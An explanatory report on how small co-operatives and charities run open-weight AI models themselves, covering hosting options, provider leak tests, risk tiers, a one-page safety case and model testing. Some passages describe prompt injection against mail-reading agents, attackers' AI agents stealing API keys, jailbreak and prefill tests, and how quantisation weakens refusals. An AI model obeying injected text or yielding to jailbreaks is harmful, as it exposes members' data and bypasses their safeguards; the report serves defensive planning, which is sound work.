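# Running AI on community-owned hardware: safety assurance, monitoring and incident response without an outside operator

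## What a community-run AI system is, and what a hosted provider would otherwise do

A community-run AI system is an AI service that a small member-run or non-profit body runs for its own people, on computers that the body or its members own. The body may be a housing co-operative, a tenants' association, a library, a clinic or a group that looks after a language. Most people instead use a hosted provider, a company such as OpenAI or Google that runs the model on its own machines and answers questions through a web page or an app. The provider also does a lot of work that its customers never see, such as repairing servers at night and blocking people who misuse the model.

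A community can run an AI system without a hosted provider because some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. This arrangement, called a community deployment in this report, can keep members' questions on the group's own machine, under the group's own rules. It also leaves the group with the work a provider would otherwise do out of users' sight, and how far members can rely on the system depends largely on whether anyone has taken on that work.

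There are few examples. *The Other AI* (Andi, 2026), written for the worker co-operative Hypha, reports a conversation with Melissa Torres of READ Coop, the co-operative behind the handwriting-recognition service Transkribus. At the time of the conversation, at a conference on co-operative AI in late 2025, Torres knew of no other AI initiative under co-operative governance. Several others have started since then, most of them only months old.

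### From a question to an answer

A hypothetical tenants' association with 400 members owns one server with one consumer graphics card. Members ask the system about 100 questions a day (3,000 a month), and two volunteers each spend four hours a week on it. One member wants to know how much notice her landlord must give before entering her flat.

She types the question into a chat page that looks much like ChatGPT. The page checks who she is and passes the question to the inference server, the program that loads a model and answers requests to it, such as Ollama, llama.cpp or vLLM. NGI Zero, a European programme that funds open internet software, describes about the smallest set-up possible, in which Ollama runs the model, a desktop program called Jan supplies the chat window, and the two communicate through a local address on one computer. If a steward opens that address to the internet without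 requiring a log-in, anyone who finds it can use the model, and researchers who scan the internet do find such servers.

Larger installations put a gateway between the chat page and the models, a program that checks keys, chooses a model and tracks usage. *Inference Architecture*, from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), describes one application server that runs both the chat page (Open WebUI) and the gateway (LiteLLM), with six Mac Studio desktop computers behind it to run the models. A fault in one Mac stops part of the service, but a fault in the application server stops all of it, even if all six Macs are working.

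The model is a file of numbers called weights. *Running open LLM models*, by the British civic-technology charity mySociety, describes them as the strengths of the connections in a big network, which training adjusts step by step. Publishers often round the weights to fewer bits, a process called quantisation, so that the file fits on cheaper hardware, but this makes the model somewhat less faithful to the original. The charity's test model had 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 at 4 bits, and the rounded version only just fitted on a laptop's graphics processor. Memory is usually the constraint, according to ESIIL's guide for scientists, *llm hosting data centers*, because the weights have to fit in the graphics card's memory and a long conversation needs more on top.

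A general model may never have seen the association's repair policy, and it may well have learned another country's tenancy law. Many groups therefore add a document store, a searchable collection of leaflets, minutes and legal guides. Before the model answers, a program searches the store for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. ESIIL counts the store as a further layer that someone has to host and govern. If nobody updates the leaflets when a rule changes, tenants will be given the old rule.

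Some systems also connect the model to tools such as web search, a calendar or a mail account. A model that can act through such tools is called an agent. NGI Zero gives the example of a journalist whose agent summarises interview transcripts overnight on her own machine. The tenants could let an agent send letters to the landlord as well as draft them, but a mistake might then reach the landlord before any member had read the letter.

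The system runs on hardware that needs power, cooling, a network connection and occasionally a new disk. The stewards are the volunteers or employees with administrator access. The invented association has two, and most of what follows depends on what they can do in a combined eight hours a week.

### Who owns the machine

The simplest arrangement is a server or small cluster that the group owns outright. Te Hiku Media, in the far north of New Zealand, is a long-running example. According to RNZ, it is a charitable media organisation that dates from 1990 and belongs to five iwi (Māori tribes). Its leaders, Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, bought their own hardware to train language models, according to Tesserato's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), which draws on an article by the journalist Karen Hao. Krug's *How a Māori Radio Station Became an AI Pioneer*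 reports from a talk by Jones that the cluster runs in Kaitaia, on ancestral land, and that the group had a working Māori speech recogniser by 2018.

The recogniser transcribes Māori with 92 per cent accuracy, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post on the blog of the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA supplied Te Hiku with graphics processors and software, so the figure is hardly independent. Accuracy drops to 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

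*Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) also lists 15 million dollars of funding among Te Hiku's achievements, and a New Zealand government science fund committed seven years of support from 2020 to its project Papa Reo. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Papa Reo as an effort to create a platform on which smaller Indigenous communities can build their own speech tools. So a community body can own its computing and continue the work for years. But Te Hiku employs specialists and trained its own speech models, so it is weak evidence about what two volunteers can sustain with a downloaded chat model.

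A second arrangement pools computers that members already own. In co/core, an experiment by the software company Graze, each new user receives credit for a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When someone spends tokens, 95 per cent go to the owner of the machine that did the work, and co/core distributes the other 5 per cent to active users each month. Its makers said on Product Hunt that the software prevents a machine's owner from seeing the work it processes, and that signed receipts record each job. But Graze warns that co/core is "not something you should trust for confidential workloads", which would include a tenant's question about rent arrears.

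SwarmLLM pools devices differently, by splitting one model's layers among them and running each share in an ordinary browser tab. In *AI Without Servers*, Pierre reports about 2.5 tokens a second for a 27-billion-parameter model split between a MacBook and an iPhone, which he puts at ten to forty times slower than a commercial service. At that speed, a 300-word answer, or roughly 400 tokens, would take 160 seconds, and answering the invented association's 100 daily questions at that length would take about four and a half hours. Pierre also notes that nobody can guarantee that each device returns the real output of its layers, a problem that a single server doesn't have.

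Sharing a model across machines works less well when they are far apart. Mesh LLM, a tool for pooling machines, excludes a machine from shared model runs if a signal takes more than 80 milliseconds to reach it and return.

Belshaw and Watson (2026), in *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*, explain why Field Station, an action lab in the north-east of England, chose SwarmLLM over co/core for a first session. They had planned to use co/core, but wanted a group to run one model together rather than trade jobs across a network. They announced a free online session of about an hour for 15 September 2026. SwarmLLM's promise that participants' words stay in the room applies slightly less well to an online session, where participants connect from home. Belshaw and Watson wanted to learn whether the tool works, whether it is slow and what kinds of work suit it. Until someone answers those questions,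 a pool of members' laptops is a demonstration and can't support a service that tenants depend on.

The Inference Cooperative belongs to neither group, since its members govern a service that runs on rented computing. Schneider registered its web address in late September 2026 and had a basic chat service running within a day or two (Schneider, 2026, *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*). Its legal sponsor is Metagov, a non-profit research network that he co-leads. His first charter gave him all the power but required a change at 50 members. The co-op reached that number in about a month, and the new charter lets members adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager. According to the co-op's *AI, governed together*, dues start at 5 dollars a month and every member gets 15 dollars of monthly credit, though this scale will have to change as use grows.

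The co-op's models are open-weight, but they run on Swiss servers and with European computing providers. This makes it a boundary case: members decide which models to offer and on what terms, but outside staff repair the hardware. That may change, because on 25 November 2026 the members approved the remit in Inference Cooperative's *Compute Working Group*, which includes maintaining computing that the co-op owns and operates. Any change of infrastructure still needs the members' consent.

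Donated computing is another borderline case. *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* reports that Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated a year of hosting and computing power for a Māori voice model. When the year ends, someone has to find another machine to run it on.

### The work a hosted provider does unseen

Providers advertise part of this work. Akamai, which sells access to open-weight models on its own cloud, promises to manage the graphics processors, serving software, scaling, access keys and "model lifecycle", meaning the introduction and retirement of versions. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs adds policy-aware failover and audit trails to AI inference grids* (2026) describes a commercial gateway that checks the identity behind each request, screens the prompt, moves traffic away from a failed site and keeps a record that an auditor can inspect. These sources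 are sales material and product news written for large customers, so they are good evidence of what the jobs are but little evidence of how well anyone does them.

A publicly run service looks more modest. The *Inference Service Overview* from Jetstream2, a computing service for American researchers, includes three things that a small group could copy: a live status page, a support address and a warning that the service may go offline for a few minutes during updates.

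The table sets the main jobs against the invented association, assuming that its stewards have installed the software and done nothing more.

| Job | What a hosted provider typically does | Who does it for the invented association |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse detection | Looks for patterns of misuse across many accounts | No one |
| Rate limits | Caps what one user can send in an hour or a month | No one, until a steward sets caps in the gateway |
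| Filters | Screens questions and answers for harmful content | The model's own training, and nothing else |
| Security patches | Updates servers, drivers and serving software | A steward, when there is time |
| Withdrawing a bad model version | Replaces it for every user at once | A steward, if one hears of the fault |
| On-call staff | Respond to alarms day and night | No one |
| Contact for complaints | Runs a support desk | Whoever happens to read the association's mailbox |

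Some of the gaps are easy to close. The group can set usage caps in the software, and they matter more on a single graphics card than in a data centre because one member's runaway script can hold up the other 399. The group can also easily name someone to handle complaints, and the law may in any case give it duties that it can't pass to a supplier.

Safety filters take more work. Public AI, a consumer co-operative that offers Swiss public models on rented cloud machines, had help from engineers at Amazon and Intel, but its *Behind the scenes* still describes a struggle over whether to put the gateway before or after the safety filter, and over how to apply the filter on the right side of the traffic. If the order is wrong, some requests may never pass through the filter. An association without such help would probably start with a guard model, a second and usually smaller model that labels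 requests or answers as safe or unsafe, and would have to check that every request goes through it. The choice of main model also matters. NGI Zero points out that volunteers publish versions of popular models with the safety training removed, which refuse less and are easier to misuse.

On-call cover is the gap that money or goodwill is least likely to close. If the two volunteers never overlap, one of them is working on the system for eight of the week's 168 hours, just under 5 per cent, so a server that fails at a random moment will almost always fail while nobody is watching it.

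The Inference Cooperative has tried a different way to address the same shortage of people, using an AI agent. Its *Agentic systems* assigns monitoring, backups and membership administration to the agent, under rules that reserve full control of the host machine for a person. The gateway also enforces a spending cap on the working groups' agents. Using the AI agent for administration removes some tedious work but adds another system that someone has to watch.

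Not every hosted provider does every job in the table thoroughly. Akamai promises not to store prompts or responses, so its staff cannot search old conversations for misuse. The Inference Cooperative offers its members models in encrypted enclaves and says it can't read what they write. Privacy and abuse detection conflict no matter who owns the machine, so a group that leaves a provider still has to balance the two.

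### Why a developer cannot recall a downloaded model

Of the jobs in the table, withdrawing a bad version changes most when the model moves to the group's own disk. A hosted provider runs the model on machines it controls. If it finds that a new version gives dangerous medical advice, it can send incoming requests to the old version instead. Every customer then gets the old version from their next question onward, even if they never heard of the fault.

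A steward who downloads an open-weight model copies the weights to a disk. mySociety notes that the file format llama.cpp reads holds all the weights in a single file. The inference server loads that file and runs the model locally, which requires neither the developer's permission nor an internet connection. The developer therefore has no connection through which to switch the copy off, correct it or learn that it exists. The developer can take down the download page, publish a warning, release a better version or change the licence for later ones, and a licence may give it grounds to sue somebody. None of these steps changes the copy on the association's server, or the rounded or retrained versions that other people have made and passed on.

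People who want to keep control of a model tend to act before they publish it. Te Hiku released its recogniser under a licence built on kaitiakitanga, the Māori idea of guardianship. Keegan, the university researcher behind the voice model on donated computing, went further and withheld that model from public release while he discussed with three iwi who should be its guardian.

Permanence is part of the model's appeal to the community that runs it. Graze traces co/core to an evening in June 2026 when, by its account, a United States export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every user, three days after their launch. An order of that kind could not have removed a model file stored in a tenants' office. But the developer cannot repair that file remotely either. If the developer discovers a serious fault, the association goes on using the faulty version until a steward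 reads about the fault, checks whether the installed copy is affected, and replaces it by hand.

### What "reliable" has to mean

Reliability in a community deployment means that the service is up, its answers are right, it stays within its permitted uses, and someone notices and acts when any of these fails. People who run ordinary web services often treat reliability as availability alone, the share of time in which the service can be used.

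These questions need separate answers because a system can do well on one and badly on another. If the invented association's server runs all month without a break but gets 2 per cent of its answers wrong, its availability is perfect, yet it has misinformed 60 tenants, some of them perhaps about a deadline for keeping their home. A server that is down for a weekend has worse availability but misinforms nobody during that time. Accuracy and permitted use can also differ. If the association permits only questions about tenancy and repairs, and a member asks how much of a painkiller she can safely take, even a correct answer breaks the rule, and a steward who checked only for accuracy would pass it.

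A hosted provider handles most of the first question and part of the third, since it enforces its own list of forbidden uses but doesn't know the association's. It can do little about the second when the answer depends on local facts, such as the association's repair policy, because nobody at the company knows them. A group that moves to its own machine therefore loses less accuracy than it might fear, at least if the new model is of similar quality.

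Most of what the association loses falls under the fourth question. When a provider's model makes a mistake, it affects many people at once, and eventually one of them knows enough to complain. On the association's server, the tenant who was given the wrong notice period may be the only person who ever sees that answer, and she is unlikely to spot the mistake because she didn't know the correct period when she asked.

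## Deciding whether to run it yourselves, and for which uses

A group that wants an AI service for its members can run its own, rent one from a hosted provider, or do both. The choice depends more on what members will type into the service and who will look after it than on which model is best.

### The case for owning

Privacy is the first reason to own the hardware. A tenant who asks about rent arrears may give her own name, her landlord's name and the sum she owes. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of six large American AI companies and found that all six feed what users type back into their models (Stanford University, *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*, 2025). Only some let consumers opt out.

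If the model actually runs on the group's own machine, the question never reaches such a company. But Ollama also has a cloud mode, and a steward who selects it sends members' questions to outside computers, perhaps without realising it.

Control is a separate argument for running the model locally. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, a newsletter article for software teams, describes three ways hosted models fail: the provider returns an error, the answers get worse while the service appears to work, or the provider withdraws access. Keeping a model on the group's own disk largely avoids the last two, but it can still break down, and outages will probably last longer. One incident at Anthropic on 25 October 2026 lasted half an hour, though it was the fourth in under two days. A dead power supply in a tenants' office might not be replaced until a volunteer has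 a free evening.

Running its own model may not save a small group money. The cheapest complete machine that the security company Dragos lists for running models privately costs 6,950 dollars, or about 116 dollars a month over five years, before electricity and repairs. If the invented tenants' association instead rented a model at 1 dollar per million tokens, and each question used 4,000 tokens including the leaflets and the answer, its 3,000 monthly questions would cost 12 dollars. A second-hand graphics card would reduce the difference, but with the new machine the association would need roughly ten times as many questions to break even, even counting its volunteers' 35 hours a month as free. A language group with thousands of hours of recordings to transcribe might get a different result.

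A group whose language no company serves may have to train its own model, as Te Hiku Media did. This is a reason to control the model, but a group can do that without owning the computer it runs on, as with the Māori voice model on donated hosting.

### The case for a hosted provider

The main argument for renting is that a provider has staff for the work that the invented association must fit into eight hours a week. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026), Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera Systems, calls self-hosting a "false comfort" for anyone who thinks it solves the security problem. He argues that it keeps data away from outside companies but makes the group's own team responsible for all operations. Lee sells security products and has large firms in mind, but his point applies even more to two volunteers.

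Attackers also look for the programs that small groups install. For about a month from 3 October 2026, they used AI agents to search the internet for exposed AI applications and steal the access keys stored in them, according to Amazon's account in Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* lists Open WebUI, LiteLLM and Ollama among the targets, all of which a community is quite likely to choose. Amazon cautioned that the attackers didn't necessarily break into every target in their records. They wanted keys to paid models, which a group that runs its own model would hold only if it also used a hosted one, for example as a backup. Even without such a key, a weak log-in could expose members' conversations.

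A contract also gives the group somebody to hold responsible. A tenants' association is unlikely to sue a multinational, but it can demand an explanation and take its money elsewhere. If a member gets bad advice from the association's own server, she can complain only to the association, which may be liable.

### What canary tokens revealed about hosted providers

Customers can read a provider's privacy policy, but they can't easily check whether the provider follows it. A team at Dragos, led by HD Moore, tested this with canary tokens, which are planted data that reveal a leak when someone uses them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the team planted canaries in two million prompts and found three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and zero-retention settings that providers ignored. Zero retention means that a provider doesn't routinely store a question or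 its answer after processing the request.

The test ran from July to November 2026. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes the method. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake log-in keys for an empty account at Amazon's cloud service. If anyone tried a key, the team could trace it to the prompt that contained it, the provider that received it and the privacy setting used.

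At least three providers showed signs of leaking customers' data, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. At one, someone took every test request the team sent during a few short periods. At the other two, the stolen requests included some the team had marked for zero retention. In the worst case, the thieves took a couple of hundred keys, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, and Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says the thieves almost certainly copied those too.

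Some prompts leaked without a break-in. In one marketplace, each request goes to the reseller with the lowest price, and a reseller who switches on logging can read and keep the request. The resellers that Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. The systems of one Chinese AI laboratory opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts the team sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention.

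An opened web address is weaker evidence of a leak than a used key. The Chinese developer MiniMax said on 24 November that its security software had extracted addresses from some requests, including zero-retention ones, and automatically visited some of them. It said it had found no other sign of prompts reaching third parties. But automatic scanning doesn't easily explain every case. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone in China opened one link 24 days after the team sent it, and that several devices opened it afterwards.

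OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, responded on 22 November. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had dropped three providers, removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list and notified all customers who might be affected. An endpoint is a provider's entry point for one model. OpenRouter removed some endpoints only as a precaution. It also said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

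OpenRouter hasn't named the three providers it dropped. Its announcement links to statements by Novita, Phala and Together, but that doesn't mean any of them was among the three. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises what these companies admitted. At Together, an AI coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. At Phala, an attacker broke into a server that was handling requests from OpenRouter. Novita misconfigured its routing and sent some requests to MiniMax for more than five months. A volunteer steward could just as easily make at least two of these mistakes, exposing a credential and misconfiguring the routing.

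The findings give more reason to doubt the zero-retention label than to doubt hosting in general. A provider using the label promises not to keep prompts, but an intruder already on the machine can copy a prompt before the provider discards it. The promise also binds only the company that first receives the request, although the prompt may pass through several others.

This test can't establish an industry-wide leak rate, because Dragos chose which services to test. The count of three is a minimum, since a thief who copied prompts without touching the bait would have gone unnoticed. Techno-Science notes that the study doesn't show that every provider discloses conversations. Dragos also didn't compare the providers with self-run servers. An intruder might stay longer on the association's machine than at a large provider, because no research team is testing the association's machine with bait.

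*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work. Otherwise, exposure is smallest when a team deals directly with a large provider rather than through a reseller or router, though Dragos also saw large American providers open planted addresses after a request.

For the invented association, renting would be cheaper and easier to staff, but owning would better protect its members' privacy, since their questions describe debts and disputes with named landlords. It could reasonably own a server if both volunteers will commit to running it for a year, and rent directly from one provider if they won't. It could also keep sensitive work on its own server and send only harmless jobs, such as translating a poster, to a hosted model. But then members would have to remember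 which system to use for each job, and the stewards would have two systems to look after.

If the association rents through OpenRouter, a steward should restrict requests to zero-retention endpoints and disallow data collection, which is allowed by default. Turning off training in the account settings isn't enough, because requests can still go to providers that store prompts without training on them. A steward can also plant one or two of the association's own canaries and treat any use of one as an incident.

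### Sorting uses by what a wrong answer would do

Some organisations already decide which uses of AI to allow based on the information staff enter. Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, forbids its staff to give confidential or personal information to generative AI. It makes an exception for closed models on its own premises, depending on the material's classification, once it has confirmed that the environment is secure. These rules protect the information staff enter, but they don't prevent wrong answers. A wrong answer can lead to a tenant losing her home, whether the model runs in a data centre or in the office.

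The stewards therefore need to sort uses by outcome as well. They can start with a list of what members ask, or with last month's enquiries at the office if the system isn't running yet. For each use, they write down the worst plausible mistake. They then ask how bad the result would be, whether the member could spot the mistake herself, and whether anyone could undo it. The table shows this for the invented association.

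| Use | Worst plausible mistake | Can the member check it? | Can anyone undo it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter about a broken boiler | Wrong date or a rude tone | Yes, she knows the facts | Yes, until she sends it | One |
| Translating a meeting notice | Wrong room or time | Partly | Yes, with a phone call | One |
| Translating an eviction notice | Wrong deadline | No | Perhaps not | Two |
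| Explaining a notice period or benefit rule | She gives up a right or a payment | Only against a source | Sometimes | Two |
| Advising on a dose of medicine | Poisoning | Only against the packet | No | Two, or forbidden |
| Sending letters to the landlord unattended | A letter that admits a debt or ends a tenancy | Not before it arrives | Perhaps not | Three |

Tier one covers drafting and ordinary translation. The member reads the result before she uses it, and no further check is necessary. Tier two covers advice on rights, benefits or health, where the member asks because she doesn't know the answer. The system should show her the source passage and its date, and tell her how to reach a human adviser. For urgent matters, a person should check the answer first. Tier three covers actions the system takes on its own. These should be off by default, and a group that allows one should begin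 with an action it can reverse, such as booking its own meeting room.

Each use takes its tier from the worst answer in its row. Translation appears in both lower tiers because a member who asks for a translation usually can't read one of the two languages, so she can't check the result, and how much that matters depends on the document. Tier three also has the danger of prompt injection, which the lower tiers mostly lack. An agent that reads incoming mail may encounter text that the model treats as an instruction, against its operator's wishes, and act on it before anyone looks.

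The member sees only one chat box, and a conversation can change tier halfway through. A tenant who asks for help with a letter about damp may go on to ask whether she can stop paying rent until the landlord fixes it. The stewards could train a classifier to notice the change, but with four hours a week each they would do better to apply the tier-two rules for sources and adviser contacts to every answer. This adds a little clutter to harmless answers. The law has its own risk categories, so a use in the group's lowest tier may still carry legal duties.

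### How many wrong answers members act on

Sorting uses shows where harm could happen. A short calculation gives an idea of how often. Suppose that 2 per cent of the invented association's answers are materially wrong, meaning wrong in a way that could change what a member does, and that members act on one wrong answer in ten. The number of wrong answers that members act on in a month is then

3,000 answers × 0.02 × 0.1 = 6.

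Of the month's 60 wrong answers, six lead someone to do something she shouldn't. This assumes that 2 per cent of answers are wrong and that one in ten wrong answers leads to such an action. The association can measure the first rate by testing the installed system, but the second is harder to learn because members often don't notice the mistake.

A source link doesn't reduce the 60 wrong answers, but it does reduce the six mistaken actions a month. If half the members who would have acted on a wrong answer open the source first, and four in five of those notice that it disagrees with the answer, the link prevents 40 per cent of the mistaken actions and leaves 3.6 a month. It prevents none if the leaflet itself is out of date.

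A human check can do better but takes time. Suppose a person who knows tenancy law catches nine in ten wrong answers and needs five minutes per answer. Checking all 3,000 answers would reduce mistaken actions from six a month to 0.6, but it would take 250 hours, about seven times what the two volunteers have between them. The association could instead hold back for checking only the answers to urgent questions, such as those about eviction, court dates and appeals. If members ask 200 such questions a month, and the answers lead to three of the six mistaken actions, checking them would take about 17 hours and leave 3.3 mistaken actions a month.

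The source link and the limited human check do almost equally well when measured by the number of mistakes, but very differently when measured by the time members spend fixing them. Suppose an urgent mistake takes a member 40 hours to fix and any other mistake takes one hour. Without controls, members would lose 123 hours a month (3 × 40 + 3 × 1). The table repeats this calculation for each control, assuming that the link adds nothing where a person has already checked the answer.

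| Control | Mistaken actions a month | Members' hours lost | Checker's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 123 | 0 |
| Source link on every answer | 3.6 | 74 | 0 |
| Human check of 200 urgent answers | 3.3 | 15 | 17 |
| Source link and urgent check | 2.1 | 14 | 17 |
| Human check of every answer | 0.6 | 12 | 250 |

In this invented example, checking 200 answers prevents nearly as much loss as checking all 3,000. The same will be true wherever a small, recognisable group of questions accounts for most of the possible harm. But the system has to recognise those questions, and if it misses half of the urgent ones, much of the benefit is lost.

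The calculation has other weak points. Members may be more likely to act on an urgent answer than on a casual one, which would raise the first figure in the table. Mistakes also arrive in groups, since one outdated leaflet can mislead every tenant who asks about the same rule. Some losses, such as a tenancy, can't be put right in 40 hours or any amount of time. Even with both controls, the association should expect about two mistaken actions a month. If these occur independently, at least one will happen in roughly seven months out of eight. When members decide whether to accept that, they should compare it with what they would do otherwise, which may be to ask a neighbour or wait three weeks for an advice clinic.

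### A one-page safety case

The community should write down its decision, because the people who made it will eventually leave. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Large organisations may need hundreds of pages for one, but a community can manage with a single page in six parts.

The claim comes first, and it has to be specific enough to turn out false, such as a list of permitted uses with an expected number of mistakes. "The assistant is safe" is too vague. The setting covers who uses the system and which machine and model it runs on, since evidence about one model is of little use in judging its replacement. The evidence should be things somebody did, such as a test with a date and a score, and not a developer's general assurances. The part on what the case doesn't cover is the easiest to leave out and often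 the most useful to a new steward. At least one person who didn't build the system should sign the case. The last part lists the events that would lead to the case being withdrawn, and what would then happen to the service.

Here is one for the invented association.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Members may use the assistant for drafting, translation, and questions about tenancy and repairs. We expect about two mistaken actions a month, and fewer than one on an urgent matter. |
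| Setting | 400 adult members, about 100 questions a day, one server in the office, one named model version. Every answer shows its source. An adviser checks answers about eviction, court dates and appeals before members see them. |
| Evidence | Our acceptance test of 1 March, in which 2 per cent of answers were materially wrong. A trial in which the system held back 19 of 20 urgent questions. The adviser's log, which shows 17 hours of checking last month. Our estimate that members act on one wrong answer in ten is a guess. |
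| Not covered | Health and immigration questions. Languages other than English and Spanish. Any action without a person. Answers that members pass on to people outside the association. |
| Who signs | The chair, the adviser and one steward. The case expires after six months. |
| What would withdraw it | A member misses a legal deadline because of an answer. A new test finds more than 4 per cent wrong. Someone changes the model without repeating the test. The adviser is away for more than three days. We then allow drafting and translation of routine notices only, until the signatories meet. |

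An acceptance test, in the third row, is a fixed set of checks that the installed system must pass before members use it and again after every change. The stewards will need the last row when something goes wrong. If the adviser falls ill, for example, nobody has to argue about whether to suspend legal questions, because the association has already decided.

Critics object that a safety case can become a formality. The people who write it want to run the system, so they look for evidence that it's safe and stop when they have enough. Once the chair has signed, the page goes into a folder, and the system changes until the page no longer describes it. The zero-retention label shows how this can happen. Providers published a reassuring statement, customers relied on it, and nobody outside seems to have tested it on a large scale until Dragos sent its bait.

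OpenRouter is now adapting the Dragos method so that it can repeat the tests, and it requires providers to pass validation before it restores an endpoint's label. An association can respond in the same way on a small scale. Each month, someone who didn't write the page can pick one line and try to prove it wrong, for example by asking the assistant about an eviction date to see whether the answer is held for the adviser. The expiry date also helps, because the assistant stops taking legal questions if nobody renews the case.

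The reply is only partly convincing for a group this small. The person responsible for withdrawing the case may be the volunteer who spent the winter building the system, and she will be tempted to sign again. If the association knows a steward from another group, that person would find it easier to refuse.

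## Choosing the model and testing it as installed

The safety case for the invented tenants' association names one model version and relies on one acceptance test. A developer's published scores can't replace that test, because the developer usually measured the full-precision model, with its own settings, on data-centre hardware. The stewards run a compressed copy with a template, a limit on conversation length, a store of leaflets and a system prompt (standing instructions that the software puts before every conversation). Some groups also retrain the model. Each of these can change what the model answers and refuses.

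Published scores and file sizes still help with a shortlist. *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026) gives sizes for one model with 8 billion parameters: about 15.3 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and 4.7 after 4-bit compression. If the association's card has 16 gigabytes of memory, the original would leave almost no room for conversations, while the compressed copy would leave plenty. A model with 32 billion parameters would need about 19 gigabytes even at 4 bits, so it wouldn't fit, which is a real loss. In the OLMo-2 family that mySociety tried, the 32-billion version scores closer to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The charity could run the 7-billion version, but had to write more detailed prompts for it.

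### What government evaluations cover

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tests some open-weight models around the time of their release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, but that its safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but working as an agent, it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

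CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, because a group hosting the model itself would start the same way. But it used data-centre processors, so the findings are weak evidence about models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

CAISI's procedure is easier to borrow. To rule out configuration errors, CAISI reproduced two of the developer's published scores, one on graduate-level science questions and one on a mathematics contest. It also found that the same weights scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on its own mathematics tests without a prompt that the developer supplies. A steward can do a similar check with 100 questions from a public benchmark. If the published score is 80 per cent, chance alone can move the result by about 8 points either way, so a score of 60 suggests a mistake in the installation.

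Other official evaluations are narrower or less relevant to a community's needs. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly with the British government's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking ability. For the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI tested hacking, software, science and mathematics. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an overall ranking. None covers tenancy law or a minority language. CAISI is also a government body comparing foreign models with domestic ones. When NIST announced its first DeepSeek evaluation, the US Commerce Secretary presented it as proof that American AI dominates, so the measured refusal rates are a better guide than the headlines.

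### How compression changes refusals

A 4-bit copy of a model rounds each weight to one of 16 values. Each rounding error is small, but together the errors change the probability of every possible next token. The most likely token usually stays the same, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, their order can swap. Because each new token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the answer may also change. This matters particularly for refusals, since whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few tokens of its reply.

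*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 versions of six models, most of them compressed, for answer quality and for how often they refused harmful requests. In nine versions, quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A steward who tried a few ordinary questions would probably have approved all nine. In the table, names beginning with Q are compression levels in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp reads, and the digit is roughly the number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are other compression methods, both 4-bit.

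| Compression | Versions tested | Quality steady, refusals down at least 10 points | Rejected after safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1, and 1 borderline | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The largest models had about 7 billion parameters, each test was a single question in English, and AI models marked the answers. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 90 per cent of the answers it re-marked, and it didn't rate any of the dangerous versions as safe.

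Compressing a model can make it more or less compliant with harmful requests. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit copies of three small models with their originals, after registering the main tests in advance. In one test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The share of harmful continuations from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0 per cent at full precision to 24.2 per cent at 4 bits. In another, the models received 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to talk a model out of refusing. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent of them at full precision and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits, but the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

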